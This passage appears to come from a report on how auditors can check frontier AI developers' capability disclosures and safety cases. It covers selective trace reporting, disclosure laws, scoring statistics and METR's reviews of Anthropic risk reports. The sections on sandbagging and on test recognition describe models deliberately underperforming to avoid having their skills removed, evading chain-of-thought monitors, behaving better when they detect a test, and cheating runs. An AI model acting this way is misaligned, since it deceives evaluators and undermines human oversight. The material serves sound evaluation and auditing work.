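These protections apply only to runs that entered the log. A developer that wants a reassuring result can choose which traces to hand over without altering any of them. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 20% of its attempts. A batch of ten attempts has about an 11% chance of containing no successes. If the developer runs seven batches, the chance that at least one has no successes is about 55%. The developer can then present that batch as its evaluation. All ten traces will be genuine and complete, the hashes will match, and random sampling will find nothing wrong, because the auditor never received the other 60 traces.

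Traces can be incomplete without any intent to deceive. Teams rerun tests after fixing a bug, drop a batch that crashed or start again with a better prompt, and the discarded runs may be the ones in which the model did something alarming. The first transcripts that METR's team received covered less than half of the activity because OpenAI had searched only for the signs of intrusion it already knew about.

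The best defense is to fix the list of runs before anyone knows the results. The developer commits in advance to the model version, tasks, settings and number of attempts, and the testing software gives each run a serial number when it starts. A crashed or abandoned run then leaves a gap in the numbering that the developer must explain. Better still, the auditor can start the runs and receive the traces directly. Neither measure reveals whether the developer tried the test privately before committing and picked the settings under which the model failed. An auditor would have to look for these trials in the company's wider computing records, where a few hundred test runs can be hard to tell apart from ordinary research.

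## Capability disclosures and how to check them

A capability disclosure is a developer's account of what its model can do. Most outsiders see only the reported result, such as a score of 59% on a virology test, and not the traces behind it. The developer chose the test, the settings and the runs that count towards that score. To check the disclosure, an auditor has to work back from the score to those choices.

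### System cards, transparency reports and model reports

The most familiar disclosure is the system card, or model card, which a developer publishes when it releases a model. It usually reports test results for dangerous capabilities, describes the safeguards and gives the developer's assessment of the risk. Developers began publishing system cards voluntarily and without common rules. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) found little consistency in what the cards disclose about the tests.

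California has made part of this practice compulsory. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys the model. The report gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize four things:

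- its assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that the model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators were involved
- the other steps it took under its own published safety framework

A system card that contains this information counts as a transparency report. The law took effect on January 1, 2026. According to KPMG, New York's version takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois has passed a version that also requires annual independent compliance audits of large developers.

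A developer can satisfy California's law without giving anyone enough detail to repeat a test. *California's Disclosure Gambit* (Stanford Law School, 2026) points out that the statute does not define an adequate assessment, prescribe testing methods or forbid the release of a model that fails. The summaries also depend on the developer's own framework, which may be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The median score was 18% and the best was 34%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A developer can therefore truthfully report that a model stayed below a threshold even when outsiders cannot determine what the threshold is.

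Two provisions of the law help auditors. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that redacts a published document must also describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. An auditor therefore knows what to ask for. Stelling and colleagues say the maximum fine is $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

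Opinions differ on whether this amounts to verification. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe a design in which companies disclose their evidence and government bodies check it, though they think California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). In November the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over allegedly deceptive safety claims, as reported in Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance'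 in new lawsuit* (2026).

In the European Union, the most detailed disclosure goes to the regulator. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to providers of general-purpose AI models that pose "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. A signatory sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report, normally before it puts the model on the market. In the report, the signatory describes the model, justifies its release, states what would undermine that justification, documents the evaluations and safeguards, and includes any reports by independent evaluators. The signatory also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. The office should often do so, because a fault that affects one run in ten has only a 41% chance of appearing in five samples.

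Signing the Code is optional, and a provider may show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Act's obligations for these models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff that summer (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), so it is unlikely to re-run many tests itself. An auditor with access to a developer's Model Report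 should compare it with the public system card and seek an explanation for any test that appears only in the confidential report.

### What a disclosure needs before anyone can check it

STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues propose, lists 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum on a criterion and a full point for meeting all of it. Anyone who wants to repeat a test needs the following details:

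- the exact model version, and whether it is the one released
- the safeguards that were on, and any attempts to get around them
- the number of tasks, and how the developer chose them if it used only part of a test
- the answer format and scoring, including departures from the test designer's method
- the prompts, tools, number of tries, and limits on time and tokens
- the number of full runs, the average or best score, and the statistical uncertainty

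STREAM also covers how to interpret scores. A report should compare the model with human experts or explain why it does not. It should state which scores would be strong evidence that the dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether the developer set those thresholds before the test. It should also describe what results would have changed the overall conclusion, because otherwise an auditor cannot tell whether unfavorable results would have changed the developer's mind.

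A poor test can earn full marks if the developer describes it fully, because the standard grades only the reporting. Developers can leave hazardous details out of the public report if they share those details with an independent party, such as a government institute, and publish that party's confirmation. The confirmation helps only if readers can learn what the independent party examined.

A result also depends on the testers' skill, access and time. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every evaluation report give six kinds of context: who the auditors are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The report should also state the assumptions and limitations and give reasons for the main choices.

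Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on each item, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive information). The reports averaged 1.25 for what the testers examined and 1.15 for how they examined it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for the selection and payment of the auditors. The scores measure only openness, so a report could score 2 for review by stating that nobody had reviewed the work and explaining why.

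In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Of the 23 criteria in their comparison, at least one report fully met eight and at least partly met another eight. None met the remaining seven. No report gave an example question, a full account of elicitation or concrete conditions that would have overturned its conclusions. Anthropic, for example, reported a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons without showing any of them, so readers could not tell whether it tested planning or recall of facts.

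Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. This makes the results look like expert-level performance rather than a modest improvement, although the comparison is imperfect because the experts took one test in a harder format.

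Reed and colleagues, who looked at only three reports, thought that reporting was becoming more detailed. But in January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that public information rarely gave the precise conditions of a test or showed whether a developer had softened or withheld bad results. A better reporting format can fix the missing test conditions, but an auditor needs the full list of runs to check whether results were softened or withheld.

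### How the test setup changes the score

OpenAI's report on o3 shows that a test's answer format can obscure a difference between models. OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model can help with laboratory problems, in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggested that the new model was no better at virology. SecureBio, the test's designer, later ran both models in its recommended format, which requires the model to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Readers of the original report would have missed this nine-point gain in a worrying skill. Reed and colleagues suggest that the single-answer version may have been too easy to separate the two models. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, so there is no sign that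 OpenAI meant to mislead.

The gap can be larger with agents. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made of interactive environments, with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but 70.3% with the standard setup. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, verified the 100% score, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

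Both scores are correct. The standard setup lets readers compare models on equal terms, while the adapted setup gives better evidence of what a determined user could get from this model. For a dangerous skill, the adapted score matters more. A developer that disclosed only a standard score could understate the skill by 30 points, even if that score was correct.

### Checking a reported score step by step

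An auditor should start with the cheapest check, because an error found there may make the later ones unnecessary.

The auditor first recomputes the score from the traces, and must also establish what the developer counted as one attempt. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each task on any try. With one try per task, its expected score is 40%. If the developer allows five independent tries and counts the task as solved when any of them succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The same traces can support either score, so a disclosure that omits the number of tries is useless for comparison.

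The next step is to re-run some tasks. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, reports that outside assessors usually repeat only results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. Checking these results is a sensible way to look for problems, but to judge the overall score, an auditor also needs to re-run a random sample of tasks.

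Suppose a developer reports 80%, and the auditor re-runs 100 randomly chosen tasks and gets 70%. If the true success rate is 80%, the standard error of a score on 100 tasks, which is the typical size of its random variation, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points.

The 10-point gap is 2.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, in 1% to 2% of re-runs. With only 25 tasks, the standard error would be 8 points, and the same gap would be weak evidence of a real difference.

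This calculation treats the developer's 80% as exact. If it came from a single run of 100 different tasks, it has random error too. The standard error of the difference is then about 6 points, so the gap is only 1.6 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. This is one reason to insist that developers disclose the number of tasks and runs.

If the developer's traces cover the same 100 tasks, the auditor can compare the results task by task. For example, 15 tasks that passed for the developer might fail for the auditor, and five that failed might pass. If these changes were due to chance alone, each would be equally likely to go in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The auditor can also read the pairs of traces for the 20 tasks whose results changed.

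A real gap between disclosed and measured capability does not prove dishonesty. Most causes can be innocent or deliberate, and the auditor needs a further check to tell which.

| Source of the gap | Innocent explanation | Guilty explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The developer has since updated the model | The developer presented a stronger internal version's score as the released model's | Re-run the version named in the traces |
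| Selection of runs | The report used an average of several runs, and this run was unlucky | The developer ran the test repeatedly and published the best result | Compare the published runs with the complete list |
| Setup | The auditor's tools or token budget were worse | The developer's prompt contained undisclosed hints | Re-run with the developer's exact files |
| Tasks | A website changed and broke some tasks | The developer dropped hard tasks after seeing the results | Compare the tasks with a list fixed in advance |
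| Scoring | Someone corrected a bug in the scorer | The developer knowingly counted cheated runs as passes | Apply the same scorer to both sets of traces |
| Refusals | The auditor's access had safety filters on | The developer hid that it had tested without them | Count refusals and repeat with the filters off |

Developers have an incentive to understate a dangerous ability. If the developer reports 20% and the auditor gets 30%, the statistics are the same as for an overstated score, but the explanations that would implicate the developer now include a weaker model version, a small token budget, or filters that blocked the answers during the developer's test.

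The Frontier Model Forum notes that replication often exposes subtle faults, such as errors in the test software or a strong dependence on small changes of wording. Replication cannot show that the test measures the right thing, so someone who knows the field must also review the test's design. For example, if the concern is whether someone can make a pathogen, a quiz on general microbiology will give the same misleading score every time.

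After the re-run, the auditor should try private tasks that the developer has never seen, because a high score on a public test may reflect questions that leaked into the training data. If a model scores 80% on public tasks and 60% on private ones, the auditor still has to check whether the private ones are harder, for instance by giving both sets to human experts or to models trained before the public test existed. If those experts or models also score 20 points lower on the private tasks, difficulty probably explains the gap. Private tasks may not stay private, because running them on the developer's servers may put them in the developer's logs.

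The last step is to add elicitation. The auditor can try better prompts, give the model search or laboratory software, raise the token budget, allow more tries and, with enough access, train the model further on examples of the task (fine-tuning). McCaslin and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which single techniques like these improved results as much as using a considerably larger model would have. The auditor should increase the effort in stages and record the score at each one. If the score is still rising at the last stage, the auditor has not found the model's limit.

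Removing safeguards is part of this step, but it can lower a model's score. In two tests reported for OpenAI's o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without them, perhaps because the training that removed refusals also made the model less capable. McCaslin and colleagues therefore recommend testing both versions.

### Why it is harder to show that an ability is absent

Developers mostly want to show that their models lack dangerous abilities, which is harder than showing that a model has an ability. A single success is enough to show that a model can do something, once the auditor has ruled out cheating and hidden help. But however many times a model fails, it might still succeed on the next attempt or with a better prompt.

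The formula for sampling traces also puts a limit on what the failures leave open, with *p* now the chance that a single try succeeds. Setting the probability that all *n* independent tries fail equal to 5% gives the largest *p* that the failures do not rule out at the usual 95% confidence level:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 failures in a row, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3%.

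Even a low limit on a model's success rate may not be reassuring. A model that succeeds in 1% of tries has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row, but a user who can make 1,000 tries and recognize a success is almost certain to get one. The auditor should compare the limit with the number of tries a real attacker could make.

The attempts also have to be independent. Ten attempts at each of ten tasks provide less information than one attempt at each of 100 different tasks, because a model that lacks one piece of knowledge may fail the same task every time. A broken tool can also make every attempt fail, in which case 3/*n* reflects the broken tool rather than the model's capability. Evaluators can guard against this by first running a known solution to check that the tools work.

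Above all, the limit applies only to the elicitation method used. Suppose a model fails 300 times with a plain prompt, which puts its success rate under those conditions below about 1%. An auditor then gives it a search tool, and it succeeds in 12 of 300 tries, or 4%. The first result was correct, but it didn't limit the success rate with a search tool. An accurate disclosure would read "no success in 300 tries with this version, these tools and this budget" and avoid the word "cannot".

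A developer can make a stronger case that a model lacks a dangerous ability by using a test much easier than the real task. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice test on laboratory problems, on which science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores below that almost certainly lacks an expert's troubleshooting skill, but a score above it is only weak evidence of the skill. This stops working once models pass the easy tests. By spring 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro was at or above expert level on all six benchmarks in its report, so none of them could rule out a dangerous ability. Developers then have to use longer and more realistic tests, where a failure is harder to interpret.

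### Models that underperform on purpose

All this assumes that the model performs as well as it can. If it deliberately does worse, which is called sandbagging, its failures are neither independent nor informative about its capabilities.

Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research showed in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024) that models can deliberately underperform on tests without anyone telling them to. They gave models a multiplication test and documentation to read. In one version, the documentation stated that developers would remove the model's arithmetic skills if it scored above 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 99% when the documentation gave it a reason to do well and 34% when it gave a reason to do badly. The researchers knew what the model could do because they had set up both conditions, but an auditor with only the 34% result would have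 had nothing to compare it with.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025), a study led by AISI, tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. One team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify the sandbagging models using the models' answers, their internal activity or further training, but could not do so reliably. Methods that relied on the answers failed because the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model convincingly.

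Changes to the prompt were an unreliable way to recover the hidden ability, but training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently returned the sandbagging models to full performance. The same training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. This ambiguity is acceptable when an auditor is measuring a dangerous ability, because the higher score is the relevant one whatever the reason for the lower one. However, the experimenters had trained these models to underperform, and the method might not work on a model that developed the behavior without such training.

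Reading a model's reasoning text gives partial protection against sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. In *LLMs Can Covertly Sandbag on Capability Evaluations Against Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Chloe Li, Mary Phuong and Noah Siegel (2025) prompted models to sandbag while a second model monitored their reasoning. The monitor missed 16% to 36% of the cases in which the models succeeded in underperforming. Such a monitor is useful, but a low score may still be deliberate even when the monitor flags nothing.

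Fine-tuning requires more access than most outside testers get. An auditor who can only send queries can still look for unexpected failures, such as when a model solves hard problems in ordinary virology but fails easier ones whose wording mentions weapons. This pattern is a reason to ask for deeper access, but it doesn't prove sandbagging, because refusals, filters or deliberate removal of knowledge could also cause it.

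### Models that recognize tests

A model can adapt its behavior to a test only if it can tell the test from ordinary use. Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to judge which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. This means that, given one random test and one random real conversation, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. The human comparison group scored 0.92. Both people and models did better on agent tasks than on chats. This is concerning because the most important dangerous-capability tests now use agents.

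A model can recognize a test without behaving differently. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI examined whether recognizing a test causes a change in behavior. They had trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning indicated that they were being tested, and more when it indicated that they were not. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore come from better recognition of tests.

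Anthropic found a similar effect in 2025 by examining a model's internal activity. According to its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model expressed suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of the conversations run by an automated auditor. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. The 13% includes only expressed suspicion, so the true share could be higher.

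These experiments used models now more than a year old, and auditors should assume that current ones recognize tests at least as well. A disclosure should therefore state how often the model's output mentioned that it might be in a test, and whether its scores differed in those runs. The auditor can make tests harder to spot by building them from real work, with ordinary file names, incomplete instructions and no obvious puzzle. To check the disguise, the auditor can give the model a mix of disguised tests and genuine tasks in random order and ask it to tell them apart. If it does no better than chance, the auditor has some reason to trust its behavior, though a model that hides its abilities could also hide that it had recognized the tests.

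## Safety cases and their outside reviews

A safety case is a structured, written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It sets out the reasoning that leads from test scores to a decision about whether to release a model. That reasoning can be wrong even when the scores are complete and correct.

### Where safety cases come from and how they are built

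Safety cases come from industries where one failure can kill many people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Britain's offshore oil industry adopted them after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, and aviation and the railways use them too. The regulator typically sets a goal, such as an acceptably low risk of explosion, and the operator has to show how its plant meets it. This approach suits new or unusual designs that don't yet have a good rulebook.

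Engineering standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much checking a given level of risk requires. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that frontier AI has no such standard, so developers have to decide for themselves how much checking is enough.

A safety case starts from a top claim, such as "deploying this system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Nobody can test that directly, so the developer breaks it into narrower claims until each one is specific enough for a record to support or contradict it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) mainly uses two kinds of step. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as one claim for each kind of attack. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing, such as skill at breaking into a power grid, with a claim about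 something similar that is easier to test, such as a score on hacking exercises.

Each step rests on an assumption, which the developer should state. Decomposition works only if the parts leave nothing out, and substitution works only if the substitute is similar enough to the original. The developer should also list the defeaters, which are facts that would stop the evidence from supporting the claim.

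The main types of argument in AI safety cases are inability (the model could not do the harm even without safeguards), control (it could, but the safeguards prevent it), trustworthiness (it could, but it reliably behaves well) and deference (people rely on the judgment of an AI adviser they have reason to trust). Inability is the simplest. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability argument for several dangers at once, with a list of capability red lines and evidence that the system crosses none.

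### An inability argument about cyberattacks

The example below follows the template by Goemans and colleagues but uses invented numbers. The developer's top-level claim is that releasing its model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, even with every safeguard off.

The developer divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. It can list the conventional kinds and test the model on them, but it cannot test for attacks that nobody has thought of. For those, it plans instead to monitor the model's use and wider threat reports, revise the safety case if something new appears, and take the model offline in an emergency.

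For conventional attacks, the developer describes scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. It begins with the easiest one that could do serious harm, in which a person with some technical background but no security training uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer claims that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. It reasons that if the model cannot help with the easiest attack, it is unlikely to help with harder ones.

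The developer cannot let anyone attack a real power grid, so it uses capture-the-flag exercises instead, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string. There are 40 exercises on finding flaws and 40 on exploiting them. In a trial, apprentices with internet access solve an average of 16 of the flaw-finding exercises and non-experts solve six. The developer sets the danger threshold at 12, below the apprentices' average, to leave a margin for error.

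The model then attempts the exercises as an agent, with occasional hints from a human tester. It solves seven of the flaw-finding exercises and four of the exploitation exercises, against a threshold of ten. Both results support the claim only if the model could not have done much better. The developer therefore argues that its testers tried hard enough and that the model did not deliberately underperform. It supplies a log of the prompts and tools the testers tried, the model's scores after fine-tuning on solved exercises, and the traces of all 800 runs, ten for each exercise.

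This argument suited the models of 2024. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the developer of a leading model could hardly make it about cyberattacks, and would have to argue from its safeguards or the model's good behavior instead. An argument from safeguards needs more evidence because it has to cover every way someone can reach the model.

### How an auditor tests the case

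The auditor starts with the lowest-level claims and asks for the record behind each one. Goemans and colleagues name most of the defeaters listed here.

| Lowest claim | Record to ask for | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model solves seven of 40 flaw-finding exercises | Traces, scorer output, and the task list from before the test | The scorer counted interrupted runs as failures |
| Apprentices solve about 16 | Results for each participant, and how the developer recruited them | Real attackers are more skilled or more determined than the participants |
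| The exercises predict skill against real infrastructure | Expert reviews, and comparisons between exercise scores and real work | The developer chose exercises at which its model does badly |
| The scenario is the easiest dangerous one | The risk analysis, and outside experts' comments on it | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
| The testers drew out the model's full ability | Scores after each improvement in prompts and tools | Attackers have better tools, or private data for fine-tuning |
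| The model did not underperform on purpose | Scores before and after fine-tuning | The demonstrations used in fine-tuning were poor, so the ability stayed hidden |
| The developer would stop a new kind of attack in time | Monitoring logs and the results of emergency drills | The harm comes too fast, users have downloaded the model, or the company is reluctant to withdraw it |

Suppose the auditor reads the traces for the 33 flaw-finding exercises that the model failed. In five of them, the model had found the flaw but reached its token limit before submitting the answer. With a higher limit, it would probably have solved 12 exercises, which is the threshold. The reported score of seven is correct under the stated settings, but it no longer supports the claim it was cited to support.

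Auditors cannot detect a bad inference by checking the records. Feakins and colleagues object that the template connects the claim of "no risk" from novel attacks directly to evidence, without an argument. The objection is sound because a monitoring plan may limit the damage from a new kind of attack but cannot show that the model poses no risk of one. An auditor should ask the developer to claim only that it would detect and stop such attacks quickly, and then test that claim.

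Assumptions that the developer doesn't support with evidence need particular attention. Goemans and colleagues make three such assumptions. The first, that conventional and novel attacks together cover all attacks, is true by definition. The other two are that the developer has thought of every relevant feature of the exercises and of every important reason why a model might score too low. These two could be false, and an auditor can test them by looking for a counterexample.

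The template also measures danger by how much the model raises an attacker's skill. A model would therefore pass even if it let one scammer run a thousand campaigns at once, as long as each was no more sophisticated than before. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave it to future work.

The auditor then asks what the developer left out, such as tests that staff planned but did not report, objections from internal reviewers, and incidents that the people who wrote the case never heard about. As with a capability disclosure, the auditor should also ask which result would have changed the conclusion.

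Because there are always more possible defeaters than time to investigate them, Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking them by how likely each one is to hold, how much it would damage the logic and confidence in the top claim, and how much work it would take to resolve. In the example, the token limit comes first because it is plausible, it would overturn the result, and the auditor can check it in an afternoon by rerunning the 33 failed exercises with a higher limit.

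### Combining confidence in the premises

A case made of strong premises can still be weak as a whole. Suppose a top claim depends on ten premises, and each is 95% likely to be true. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are true is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, or 60%.

If they are not independent, the answer depends on how the possible errors overlap. Each premise has a 5% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false cannot exceed the sum of those chances:

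1 − (10 × 0.05) = 0.50, or 50%.

Ten premises that are each 95% likely have at least a 50% chance of all being true. The chance is exactly 50% only if no two premises are ever false together, and it rises to 95% if all ten are always true or false together.

Barrett and colleagues applied both calculations to a seven-component part of the cyber template. With either method, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component to reach 95% confidence in the whole. They doubt that anyone could justify such figures for judgments about uncertain future events, and a complete safety case has many more components.

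The individual probabilities are also hard to justify. Barrett and colleagues propose having language models play a panel of experts, so that an outsider can repeat the procedure and see the reasoning. But repeating an estimate does not make it accurate, and they conclude that the exercise is useful mainly because it improves the safety case.

The arithmetic is most useful to an auditor for deciding which premises to examine. Suppose nine of the ten premises are each 95% likely to be true and the other is 70% likely. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 44%. Raising the weak premise to 95% increases that chance to 60%, while raising one of the strong premises to 99% increases it only to 46%.

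Developers can also support a claim with two separate arguments, either of which would be enough. If each is 90% likely to hold and they are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%. But if both rely on the same premise, and that premise is 95% likely to be true, the chance that both fail is more than 5%, because both fail whenever the premise is false.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a shared premise of this kind. Its section on misalignment, meaning models that act on aims their developer would reject, has eight main claims. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), an outline of the argument, many of them depend on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". These are abilities to undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. The lack of observed serious misalignment is good evidence that there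 is none if a model lacks these abilities, but very weak evidence if it has them, in which case several claims fail at once. An auditor should therefore spend more time on Claim 1 than on claims that no others depend on.

A system may be safe for reasons that its developer never mentioned. If there is a 60% chance that every premise in a safety case is true, the chance that the system is safe may therefore be higher than 60%. For the same reason, an auditor can agree with the conclusion and reject the argument for it, as METR did in May 2026.

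### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports have the parts of a safety case, with a top claim about risk, sub-claims and evidence. METR has reviewed several of them with access to non-public material.

Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic put the risk at "very low but not negligible". It argued that the models were unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide their reasoning on such tasks, and were unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

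For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft critique by its stress-testing team, samples of data from its alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier internal ruling on the model's autonomy. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it expected its assessment to depend on and asked the company to confirm or deny each one.

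In one answer, Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can make that reasoning less trustworthy. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR tried to check the other answers by interviewing staff who had not seen them. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistency. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

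METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. It disagreed mainly about simple deception. Opus 4 might recognize a test, or avoid mentioning a bad motive, without any written reasoning, which would make Anthropic's alignment tests weaker evidence than the report implied. METR also wanted to know how Anthropic had judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data, since that difficulty depends on the company's precautions.

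An earlier draft of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The published version, which covers the revised report, lists three significant and nine minor issues, some of them new.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR read the five passages that Anthropic had redacted and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but was uncertain about the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR thought the model could probably tell that many test scenarios were artificial, and it knew of misbehavior that the tests had missed. While measuring the models' abilities, METR had found 19 cheating runs by Opus 4.6, compared with five by its predecessor, although the setups and detection methods differed.

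Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention. In a private answer, it then told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less concerned about this ability, but thought it slightly more likely that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

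Anthropic revised the report after seeing METR's draft, and METR removed two significant and six minor issues. One of these was a request for testable statements of what abilities a model would need to commit sabotage. METR dropped or downgraded some other issues because of private answers that are not in the public report, so readers have to trust METR's judgment on them. In its summary of the first version of the review, METR (2026) said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This evidence was not part of Anthropic's argument and would not have been available before release.

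METR's objections were strongest in May 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February had put the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development at very low. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how the survey worked:

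- The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen such answers are compatible with a risk of 1% or 49%, so they cannot support "very low".
- Five people first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, and reported afterwards that no participant believed the model met the threshold.
- One of the five had never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no.
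- The survey opened by telling staff that it was a main input to ruling the threshold in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".

METR also found that Anthropic's conclusion would not have followed even if every survey answer had been accurate. Anthropic had argued that the model could not fully automate AI research, but AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose its direction.

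METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic was expected to correct the description of the missing answer, and METR updated its review to remove one significant and one minor issue, but the other significant issues, including the 50% option, remained.

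Anthropic could veto publication of both 2026 reviews. A veto can bias the published record, because readers see only the reviews that the company allows. METR was free to tell the public that each review was under way, so people would have noticed if one had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let the company redact sensitive details but not block a review.

METR had less access for its October 2026 review of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had by then announced broader access for outside evaluators, but METR's engagement began before the announcement. A reviewer who has only the report can find weak reasoning in it but is unlikely to detect false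 statements of fact.

### A safeguard that did not run

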